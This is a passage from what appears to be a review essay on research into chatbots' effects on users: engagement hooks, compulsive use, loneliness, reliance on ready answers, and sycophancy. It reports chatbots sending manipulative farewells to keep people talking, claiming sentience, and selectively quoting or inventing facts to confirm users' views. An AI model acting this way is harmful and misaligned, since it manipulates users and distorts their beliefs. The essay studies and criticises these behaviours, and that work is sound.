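The researchers then tested the effect on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and sent a goodbye message. The chatbot gave either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. After the neutral farewell, they sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot wrote that it wanted "to say one more thing" before they left, they sent an average of 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four tactics also increased all the measures of use, but by less.

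Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, this is causal evidence that a single sentence can keep people talking. Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger contributed to the number of messages people sent in response to all five tactics, but enjoyment didn't explain the effect. The researchers estimated that in about three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person said again that they wanted to leave, though all these messages would count as engagement in a message log.

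In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" message worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so the chatbot didn't need to build a long relationship first.

The extra time was still only 82 seconds, and the researchers had told participants when to say goodbye, so some may not have wanted to leave. The experiments also didn't test whether people came back the next day. In another experiment, people who read an exchange with a needy or controlling reply were more likely to say they would stop using the app, which suggests that some hooks lengthen a session but reduce future visits. The "one more thing" message didn't have this effect. A company that compared the hooks in A/B tests might therefore end up with the one that users object to least.

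### Long conversations and compulsive use

It is harder to learn what keeps people talking to chatbots for hours. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had, by their own or their families' account, harmed them psychologically. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. They continued more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient.

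These are correlations, and the researchers adjusted for how far into a conversation each message came but not for how absorbed the person already was. Someone who is becoming attached to a chatbot may bring up romance and also keep talking. The chatbot was also much more likely to express romantic interest after the user had done so. Researchers would have to vary such replies at random, as De Freitas and colleagues did with farewells, to find out whether they prolong conversations. It would be unethical, however, to encourage delusions in vulnerable people.

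The analysis covers only 19 people, who were recruited because of harm, so we also can't tell how often this happens to chatbot users in general. Most of the messages came from conversations with GPT-4o, but the analysis doesn't show whether the April update, or any other use of engagement signals, was responsible.

Compulsive use can take several forms. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. They identified three types:

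- **Escapist roleplay** (125 cases): people became absorbed in fictional worlds and characters they had created with the chatbot.
- **Pseudosocial companionship** (86 cases): people became attached to the chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist.
- **Epistemic rabbit holes** (13 cases): people kept pursuing questions and information.

The other 110 accounts had no clear type. Of the 197 accounts that mentioned symptoms, 109 described chatbots dominating the person's thoughts or behaviour, and 63 described conflict with schoolwork or other responsibilities. Only 24 mentioned changes in mental ability, such as getting worse at writing. These numbers cover only people who chose to post, so we can't use them to estimate how common chatbot addiction is. Nobody tested the posters' abilities or diagnosed them.

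Shen and colleagues attribute much of the appeal to what they call the "AI Genie", meaning that people can get exactly what they want with very little effort. Tuning a chatbot for engagement might increase this appeal, but a chatbot that only followed instructions well would also have it. Someone who can generate endless episodes about a favourite character may find it hard to stop, even if the chatbot was not tuned to keep them using it.

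### Does liking a conversation mean it helped?

Companies that train on ratings assume that people's approval is at least a rough guide to what benefits them. A large French trial allows a partial test of this. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked a random group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. In *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that the trial included 12,365 people, and that the AI group rated their conversations as enjoyable and, on average, more pleasant than the control group rated theirs.

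By the end of the month, however, the AI group felt lonelier than the control group, was less satisfied with life and had more depressive feelings. Its members also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is causal evidence that asking people to have these conversations made them worse off on average. Thumbs-up ratings after each conversation could have given the opposite impression.

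The trial doesn't show that the participants who enjoyed the conversations most were harmed most. It is also a poor guide to general chatbot use, because many participants wouldn't otherwise have discussed personal matters with an AI every day, and being asked to may have made them think more about being lonely. Since participants chose their own tools, the trial can't separate the effect of engagement tuning from the effect of talking to any chatbot instead of a person.

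Two smaller experiments also cast doubt on whether chatbots relieve loneliness. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 306 people assigned to give up AI chatbots for two weeks became slightly less lonely than 319 people in a control group. Those who gave up chatbots knew they had done so, and their expectations may have affected their answers. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which students texted a chatbot, texted another student or kept a journal. Texting the chatbot eased negative mood, but after two weeks only those who had texted another student were less lonely.

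In the student experiment, people's later behaviour was a better guide to what had helped them than their mood was. Those who had texted another student were the most likely to continue afterwards. This gives some support to OpenAI's view that people return to what helps them. But the finding concerns a choice between different activities. When a company compares versions of the same chatbot, return visits can be misleading, as the GPT-4o case shows.

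All three trials measured loneliness and well-being, and they show that users' approval can be a poor guide to benefits of this kind. They did not measure attention or reasoning, and someone might reason well during a conversation that they enjoyed but that left them lonelier.

### How chatbots differ from feeds

Feeds and chatbots can both give people more of what they respond to, but a chatbot can also change what it tells them. Ranking a quarrel above a bread lesson leaves the recipe unchanged, whereas a chatbot that has learned to please may leave out an unwelcome detail, such as a rush-hour restriction. The user may then make a bad decision in under a minute, and no measure of screen time would detect that harm.

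Engagement is also harder to interpret for a chatbot than for a feed. People usually open a feed without a particular request, so there is no obvious point at which it has served its purpose. Chatbot users often want something specific, and a long conversation can mean either that the chatbot is patiently helping them learn or that it keeps misunderstanding the question. A company could instead check whether users got what they came for, though this works less well for companionship or casual conversation.

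A feed adapts to each viewer, sometimes within minutes. Chatbots can also adapt to individuals through memory and personality settings, but much of their behaviour comes from a model that all users share. One decision about a training reward can therefore affect hundreds of millions of people in a weekend, as happened with GPT-4o, and the company can reverse it almost as quickly.

Conversation also brings social pressure that a video feed doesn't. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, many people replied politely to chatbot messages meant to stop them from leaving. However, users can tell a chatbot to answer briefly and not ask follow-up questions. Small, deliberate signals of this kind made steering easier in Shirali's model of feeds, and they may do the same for chatbots if the chatbot keeps following the instruction.

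Researchers should also be able to isolate the effect of a hook more easily in a chatbot than in a feed. They can add a hook to an otherwise identical chatbot answer, but in a feed the hook is often the video itself.

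## Ready answers, persistence and unaided performance

A chatbot that isn't designed to maximise engagement could still weaken people's reasoning by answering their questions. Several teams have tested this by letting people use an AI assistant and then taking it away. None showed that the assistant was tuned for engagement, so these studies test the effect of ready help.

### Why ready answers might make people give up sooner

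The simplest explanation is lost practice. Someone who copies the answers to a dozen fraction problems probably misses the improvement that comes from working through them.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) propose two further mechanisms, which affect how long people keep trying. First, instant answers may lower the effort people expect a problem to need. After several problems that took ten seconds each, two minutes of work feels long, even though the problem is no harder. This effect could reinforce itself, because each time someone hands over a problem, the next one seems more of a chore to do alone. Second, people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of, so they may give up on things they could have done.

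A simple rule shows how the two differ. Suppose a person keeps trying as long as

chance of success × value of success > effort it seems to need

Our train-card buyer thinks they have a 60% chance of working out whether the card pays for itself, values the right answer at 10 units and expects the sum to take 5 units of effort. They try, because the expected value of trying is 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is more than 5. If they have got used to instant answers, the same sum may feel like 7 units of effort, and they give up. They also give up if the sum still feels like 5 units but they now put their chances at 40%, which lowers the expected value to 4. In both cases their arithmetic may be as good as ever, and a large enough reward would get them to try again. A reward would help much less if they had never learned to take a third of £120.

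### Fractions with and without GPT-5

Liu and colleagues ran three online experiments with 1,222 Americans in total. In the first, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group could ask GPT-5 for help with the first 12. The researchers had given the model every solution, so a participant who typed "answer?" got the correct answer at once. They then removed the assistant, and everyone did the last three problems alone. One of these was (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they solved.

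The second experiment repeated the first with a better design, and the third used reading questions. These were the results on the final three problems:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, better design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
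| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap measured in the first experiment is probably larger than the true effect. To make sure everyone could do basic fractions, the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group (26%) and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3%).

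If the two groups were alike at the start, the AI group included about 44 people who would have been excluded had they worked without the AI. If those 44 solved a tenth of the test problems, the other 141 must have solved about 72%, and the gap between them and the other group shrinks from 17 percentage points to two. The one-tenth figure is only a guess, but the exclusion rule could account for most of the result.

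Liu and colleagues fixed this problem in their second experiment, which had 667 participants. Everyone first did three easy problems alone, and the researchers excluded those who got none right or failed an attention check. This removed similar shares of both groups (12% and 13%). The control group also had a panel of worked examples that disappeared before the test, so both groups lost something from their screens. The gap in problems solved fell to six percentage points, which was still statistically significant but amounts to less than a fifth of a problem per person on a three-problem test. The difference in skipping problems was not significant.

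Lost practice could explain much of this smaller gap. The problem (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5 also appeared among the practice problems, so the control group had already tried it by hand and seen the solution if they got it wrong. People who practise less than the control group will fall behind it even if their own skills don't decline.

Missed practice explains the results of the reading experiment less well. Each question gave two short texts and asked how the writer of one would respond to the other. Participants answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three alone. Five questions are very little practice at something adults have done for years, yet the AI group's solve rate on the last three was 13 points lower, and it skipped significantly more of them. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time. Lower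 effort seems the more likely explanation, but this was the smallest of the three experiments, and only one question checked whether the groups had started with similar ability.

In all three experiments, the gap in skipping was about half the gap in solving. Giving up therefore accounts for at most about half of the lost performance, even if people could have solved everything they skipped. The rest came from wrong answers, which may reflect less practice or less care.

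Participants took the test immediately after losing the assistant, and they had nothing to gain from trying hard. Some may simply have been annoyed. The results are evidence of a brief after-effect, but Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether it lasts for hours or days or builds up with daily use.

### People who ask for answers and people who think aloud

In the second experiment, the losses were concentrated among people who said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They made up 61% of the AI group, and they solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group.

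Participants chose how to use the assistant, however, so asking for answers may not have caused the losses. The groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start, but so few easy problems can't reveal much about ability or motivation. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used the assistant, solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% for the control group, which had no assistant. Since neither group had used AI, the 12% were probably more motivated or more able from the start, and those who wanted answers may have been less so.

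*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) examined such differences more closely. Participants played the end of a board game while chatting with GPT-5.5, then played similar positions alone. The researchers gave the model the best next move each time, so it always had a good answer. They first studied 139 people playing Connect Four, then 111 playing Othello, in which the player with more of the 64 discs at the end wins.

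In Othello, people who more often asked the assistant what to play did better while it was available (a correlation of 0.38) but worse later without it (−0.22). Those who more often explained their own thinking to the assistant did better later without it (0.36). Explaining their thinking was also linked to better unaided play in Connect Four.

One Othello player first typed "where?!" and then "now?" four times. This player won the assisted game with 33 discs and averaged 24 in the next two games, played without help. Another asked about general principles, such as whether edge squares are usually better than middle ones, but never asked for a move. That player lost the assisted game with 19 discs and then averaged 36.

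Again, nobody was assigned to think aloud, and people who explain their reasoning may pay closer attention to any game. Li and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for three measures of skill taken before the assistant appeared, and the link remained. But these measures hardly predicted how well people played without AI, so adjusting for them does little to rule out that explanation.

The Othello study also had 100 people who never used the assistant. After the assistant was removed, those who had used it held 0.25 more discs per game than this group, with a margin of error from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more. On average, ready help did no detectable harm to later play, which is a reason not to generalise too quickly from Liu and colleagues' results. The two studies' results may differ because the Othello assistant was told to act as a coach, even though it gave moves on request, and because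 Li and colleagues recruited people who were good at writing prompts and required them to send at least five messages.

### A plain chatbot and a tutor in maths lessons

To test whether hints are better than answers, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In each of four 90-minute lessons, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised it, and they then sat an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with their books and notes, a plain GPT-4 chatbot, or a tutor version of the same model that gave hints and was instructed never to reveal the full solution. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the method in detail.

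| Help during practice | Practice mark | Exam mark |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor version | 65% | 32% |

The plain chatbot raised practice marks by 48% and lowered exam marks by 17%, both in relative terms. The exam loss was about five marks out of a hundred. The tutor version more than doubled practice marks and left exam marks almost unchanged.

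This is the best evidence that the design of the help matters, but the two versions differed in more than hints. The researchers gave the tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. The plain chatbot had neither, and it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers repeatedly asked it for answers, so its mistakes could have misled pupils.

Bastani and colleagues checked this by matching each exam problem to a similar practice problem. Where the plain chatbot's reasoning was more often wrong, pupils did worse in practice, but they did not lose significantly more marks on the matching exam problem. This suggests they had copied the answers without taking in the reasoning, right or wrong. Pupils' most common message to the plain chatbot was a request for the answer. A cleaner test would give both versions of the chatbot the solutions and vary only whether they reveal them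 to pupils.

Pupils misjudged their own learning. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

The trial covered one school and a model from 2023. Current models would make far fewer mistakes on the same problems, which should raise practice marks, but this wouldn't help much in the exam if pupils did worse because they copied answers. The exam came straight after practice, so the result shows that pupils learned less of a topic that day, not that they lost an ability they already had.

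AI-written answers can also teach. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, those who saw maths help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who had no help. Gains from ChatGPT's help and from help written by human tutors did not differ significantly. But this study's control group had no help, whereas the Turkish control group had textbooks and notes.

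### Study time since ChatGPT

These experiments last for minutes or a few lessons. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looked for changes over years in the records of ALEKS, an online maths platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems where students have to read and move a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change among fifth-graders (aged about ten).

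In a separate placement test, students also got faster at word problems when unsupervised, but not when supervised, so they probably hadn't just become quicker at maths. On supervised questions, their odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If they used to get 60% right, this would mean a drop to about 53%.

The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from 2% to 44%, because it depends on only 6,698 answers. The records also don't show who used AI, or which model. Rismanchian and colleagues point out that the odds of a correct answer rose by 85% in unsupervised tests, and argue that only AI use fits both results. The rise is good evidence that students use AI in unsupervised tests, but weaker evidence of why supervised results fell. If students' reading got worse over the same years, for example, they would also lose more marks on word problems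 than on graphs. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform.

### Judging news over four weeks

Maths problems test only part of independent reasoning. In the MIT study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked people to tell real news from fabricated news. At each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged four headlines with pictures, discussed them with GPT-4o and then judged new ones alone. The chatbot could search the web and had instructions to persuade people who were wrong. The analysis includes 67 of the 105 people who started.

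Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But when people judged new items alone straight afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of this decline came from fabricated items. Accuracy on real items stayed about the same, so people hadn't simply become readier to call everything real, which would normally have raised it.

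The judgements people made at the start of each session are a better guide to lasting loss, because two weeks had passed since they last used the chatbot. Scores on these judgements fell by 6.8 points, but the drop was not statistically significant. The margin of error ranged from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so a real loss is possible. The evidence is clearer that people did worse in the minutes after using the chatbot and had not learned to spot fabrications for themselves.

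The study's main weakness is that every participant used the chatbot. People may have been bored with the task by the third session and tired by the end of it, and they might have declined just as much after forty minutes without AI. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that finding out would require a group without AI.

### Essays and office work

Two other studies, both described in Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?*, attracted much attention but provide weaker evidence about ability. In the first, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT used EEG to record the brain activity of 54 students and other young adults while they wrote essays. Those who relied on ChatGPT showed different patterns of activity and remembered less of what they had written. Minutes later, 83% of them had trouble quoting from their own essays.

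These results don't show the accumulation of "cognitive debt" described in the paper's title. Someone who had a friend write the essay would also struggle to quote it, but could still write the next one. Kosmyna stressed that the brain areas involved are not a measure of intelligence. Undark also notes that the sample was small and came from one geographic area, and that EEG can't capture everything that goes into critical thinking.

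In the second study, researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used tools such as ChatGPT at work and collected 936 examples of that use. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more. Workers also said they spent less effort gathering information and solving problems, and more effort checking the AI's output and fitting it into their work.

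The survey relies on people's own accounts of how hard they thought, and it can't show that trusting AI makes people think less. They may trust it most on easy tasks, where there is little to think about. Lev Tankelevitch, one of the Microsoft researchers, told Undark that people may review the output less critically when they see a task as low-stakes. That can be a sensible use of their time, since an email about a meeting room needs less scrutiny than a contract.

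### When it makes sense to hand over the work

All the tests of unaided performance assume that it matters what people can do without the tool. One can object that people will nearly always have it. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up a museum's address in the notebook he always carries. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and so is part of his mind. On this view, testing Otto without his notebook is like testing someone else after removing some of their memories. Testing chatbot users without the chatbot might be a similar mistake.

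The Microsoft researchers suggest that automating part of a job could also free people to think about something harder. Our buyer, for instance, could leave the sum to the chatbot and check the rush-hour rules. None of the experiments above gave people a harder problem to spend the saved effort on, so they couldn't have detected this benefit.

The argument is convincing for an adult's long division or spelling. The tools are reliable and nearly always available, an absurd result is easy to notice, and few adults need these skills to learn anything else. It is also good for much routine office work. It covers three kinds of skill less well:

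- **Skills that other skills build on.** A calculator can do fractions, but Liu and colleagues argue that a child who doesn't understand them will struggle with algebra. Someone who already knows algebra has less to lose.
- **Skills people need when the tool fails.** Bastani and colleagues give the example of pilots, whom the US aviation regulator advised to limit their use of autopilot so that they could still fly safely without it.
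- **Judging whether to accept an answer.** A person can ask a second chatbot to check the first, but they then have to decide whether to believe the second.

Otto's notebook raises this last problem less, because he wrote the address down himself and believed it when he did, whereas a chatbot gives its user claims they have never considered. Bastani and colleagues also argue that chatbots differ from calculators because they cover far more intellectual work and are often wrong. Chatbots are wrong considerably less often now than when the trial was run. People can therefore reasonably accept more answers without checking, but they also get less practice at catching the mistakes that remain.

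### Would tuning for engagement make this worse?

Most of these experiments compared people who had an AI assistant with people who had none, so they can't separate any effect of engagement tuning from the effect of ready answers.

Engagement tuning could plausibly add to the losses, because people like getting what they asked for. The Othello player whose score rose from 19 discs to 36 complained that the assistant was "not helpful" because it kept telling them what to think about instead of which move was best. A model trained on such complaints would learn to tell players the best move.

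In the Turkish trial, however, the tutor version did less harm to learning than the plain chatbot and was also more engaging. Pupils sent it more messages and spent 13% more time with it. But a teacher was in the room to stop them opening anything else. At home, a pupil who wants the answer can close the tutor and ask another chatbot.

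## Agreeable chatbots and the checking of beliefs

A chatbot can also weaken someone's reasoning without saying anything false. Suppose our buyer writes that they are tempted by the £35 train card, and the chatbot replies that it takes a third off fares and would soon pay for itself if they travelled more. This is true, but the reply leaves out the rush-hour restriction, so the buyer meets no objection, feels surer and sees less reason to check.

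The buyer goes wrong because the chatbot selected the evidence and they don't allow for that. Lost practice isn't the problem here, since the buyer may think hard about everything the chatbot gives them.

### How true reports can mislead a perfect reasoner

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a user who reasons perfectly from what they know and can still become almost certain of something false. The user follows Bayes' rule:

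new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ its probability if the belief is false)

Suppose a chatbot user suspects that a new bus lane has slowed traffic in their town, and puts the chance at 50%. Of drivers' reports, 60% describe longer journeys if the lane has slowed traffic, and 40% do if it hasn't. Each time the user mentions the suspicion, the chatbot finds ten new reports and quotes one that describes a longer journey. If the user thinks the chatbot picked the report at random, each quote multiplies their odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. After twelve quotes, the odds have grown by a factor of about 130 (1.5¹²), and the user is 99.2% sure.

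The quotes are genuine, but they are almost no evidence that the lane has slowed traffic. The chance that at least one of ten reports describes a longer journey is 99.99% if the lane has slowed traffic and 99.4% if it hasn't. A user who knew how the chatbot chose its quotes would multiply the odds by only about 1.006 for each one, and would end up 52% confident that the lane has slowed traffic.

Chandra and colleagues use the same 60% and 40%, but they give the chatbot only two facts to choose from and let the user's stated opinion vary. Each round of conversation has four steps:

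1. The user states one of two opposite views. Someone who is 70% sure of a view states it 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. The chatbot reports a fact. In a fair round it picks one of the two at random. In a sycophantic round it gives whichever reply best supports the view the user has just stated, even if it has to invent one.
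4. The user applies Bayes' rule, assuming that every round is fair.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of several rates of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false view. This almost never happened with a fair chatbot. It was significantly more common when a tenth of the rounds were sycophantic, and it happened in half the conversations when every round was.

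A chatbot that invented facts at random also misled some users, but fewer than one that gave sycophantic replies equally often. This is because a sycophantic reply makes the user more confident in a view, so they state it more often and receive more support for it.

The user can reason as well at the end of the conversation as at the start. If real people reach false beliefs in this way, even a very confident false belief is not evidence that they have lost any ability to reason.

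Chandra and colleagues argue that real people can't be expected to resist sycophancy better than an ideal reasoner. That is true only if the chatbot is their sole source of information, as it is in the model. A real user can ask a neighbour about the traffic, or drive down the road. But real people, unlike the ideal reasoner, may prefer evidence that agrees with them. So the simulations show how a spiral could happen, but not how often it does. Some real conversations do contain a lot of encouragement. In the chat logs of people who had been harmed, Moore and colleagues found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user.

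### Would honest facts or a warning prevent it?

Chandra and colleagues first tested a chatbot that could select facts but never invent them. It misled fewer users than a chatbot that could invent facts, but the share of users it misled still rose as it became more sycophantic.

The behaviour of an always-sycophantic but truthful chatbot in this model helps explain why. When the user states the false view, the chatbot reports a fact supporting it if at least one of the two facts does, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). When the user states the true view, the chatbot reports a fact against it only if both facts point that way, which happens 16% of the time (0.4²). If the user is 50% confident, the chatbot reports facts supporting the false view 40% of the time on average, the same as a fair chatbot. But once the user is more than about 71% sure of the false view, which can happen after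 a short run of misleading facts, more than half of the facts they hear will support it, and their confidence tends to keep rising.

The researchers also modelled users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how often it was. These users were much harder to mislead. When 10% to 50% of the rounds were sycophantic, they still went wrong significantly more often than with a fair chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery was so obvious that they learned to discount it.

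Combining the two remedies did not remove the problem either. Informed users were more vulnerable to selectively presented facts than to made-up claims, probably because selection is harder to detect. This may help explain why Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose cases became well known, kept spiralling even after they began to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

### Confirming examples in a number puzzle

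Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that if a chatbot draws its examples from what a user's own guess predicts, individual users grow more confident, but the average belief across many users does not change. Each user sees roughly what they would expect to see if their guess were right, so the group learns nothing about whose guess is right.

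They tested this on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them. Many people think of "increases by two", but the rule was simply that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right, and between rounds GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. The researchers varied how it chose the sequences:

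| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Someone who guesses "increases by two" learns very little from seeing that 8-10-12 fits the rule, whereas 2-8-14 would show that the guess is wrong. GPT-5.1 with no instructions on how to choose sequences had about the same effect as a version told to confirm people's guesses. A fifth group talked to a version that praised their thinking but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of them found the rule. So praise doesn't seem to be what kept people from finding it.

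Participants couldn't propose their own sequences, which is how people normally check a guess in this puzzle, so the experiment shows what happens when the chatbot controls all the evidence. The comparison between the random list and the uninstructed chatbot was exploratory. More people in the random group failed to give a final confidence rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming sequences), but this could hardly account for the 66-point gap. The task took about five minutes and nobody had a stake in the answer. People may defend a political opinion more stubbornly than a guess about even numbers, or be more eager to hear that it is right.

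### Quarrels, politics and self-assessment

People also ask chatbots about disputes they are involved in. The Decoder quotes an example in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

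*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports how 11 models responded to posts by people whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models found the writer not at fault in 51% of cases. The paper also reports two experiments. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either an agreeable or a more critical AI reply. In the second, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with an agreeable or a less agreeable chatbot.

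After agreeable replies, people rated themselves as more in the right, by 2.04 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and 1.04 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively. The figures for real disputes are the better guide, because people know far more about their own quarrels than a story they have just read. Participants also rated the agreeable replies 9% better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

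The agreeable chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. This fits the idea that people hear fewer objections, although the researchers didn't test whether it caused the change in attitude. They also measured intentions and didn't follow up on whether anyone apologised. Every participant received AI advice, so the critical replies may account for part of the difference by making people more conciliatory. The experiments are good evidence that the tone of the advice matters, but they don't show that asking an agreeable chatbot is worse than asking nobody.

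*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked briefly about gun control with an ordinary chatbot, one told to validate them or one told to question them, while a control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment (1,019 people) covered abortion, immigration and healthcare. The third (1,183 people) tested the effects of facts and validation separately.

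The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning ones made them less so. Validation also made people more inclined to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People who think more highly of their own intelligence may check their opinions less, but the experiments did not measure checking.

The third experiment suggests that people enjoyed being validated, but that one-sided facts made their attitudes more extreme. A developer could therefore remove the compliments and leave most of the effect on people's opinions. The ordinary chatbot is also less worrying than the validating one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in the experiments by Rathje's team.

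These cases partly fit the account of manipulation as hidden influence, because users can see a chatbot's compliments but not the objections it leaves out. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the questioning ones highly biased, so they were least suspicious of the chatbots that agreed with them. The account fits less well if manipulation must be intentional, because a company can train a chatbot to please users without meaning to change anyone's opinion about gun control.

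### Warmth, trust and the decision to check

Some critics worry that a friendly chatbot discourages users from checking its answers, even when it doesn't agree with them. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Half of the participants had a neutral chatbot, and the others had one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

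Not counting AI sources, 82 participants looked something up on the web for all six questions and 63 for none. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look things up. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked it.

Warmth did not clearly affect checking. Participants checked slightly less with a warm chatbot, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable increase or decrease. When the chatbot was wrong, however, the odds that a participant would accept its answer were about twice as high if it was warm. This is weaker evidence than the doubled odds may make it seem, because the result was only moderately significant (p = 0.03), it was one of many the researchers tested, and warmth did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers.

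The link with trust is also hard to interpret. The researchers measured trust after the questions, so people may have reported more trust because they had accepted every answer without seeing it contradicted. Opening more ordinary web pages did not make people more accurate either. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions for which search results are misleading, and someone who looks up a wrong answer may find the same mistake elsewhere.

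In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), the same team found that warmth can even make a chatbot less persuasive. In the study, 407 British participants read about a flood barrier for a fictional city and decided whether to approve the budget that experts recommended. They then talked to an assistant the researchers had instructed to argue against the experts. All versions of the assistant used the same arguments, but some were warm, some explained the arguments through the participant's job or hobbies, and some did both.

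The plain, neutral assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only the personal context made it about seven points less persuasive on a 100-point scale. With both, it was about as persuasive as the plain version. Perhaps praise or a forced analogy with someone's hobby made the assistant seem less competent, or made people suspect it was trying to win them over.

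None of this detectably changed what people decided. In every version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget now rejected it, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it now approved it. The decision had no correct answer and nothing at stake, so we can't say that anyone decided badly. But a calm list of one-sided arguments seems to be enough to change many people's decisions on an unfamiliar subject.

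The hidden-influence test is inconclusive here. Participants could read and weigh every argument, so this looks like ordinary persuasion. But they didn't know that the assistant had instructions to support one side. If they had known, they might have asked how the other side would reply. The warmth was visible, but if it made people more willing to accept a wrong answer, they may not have noticed.

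### Sponsored books

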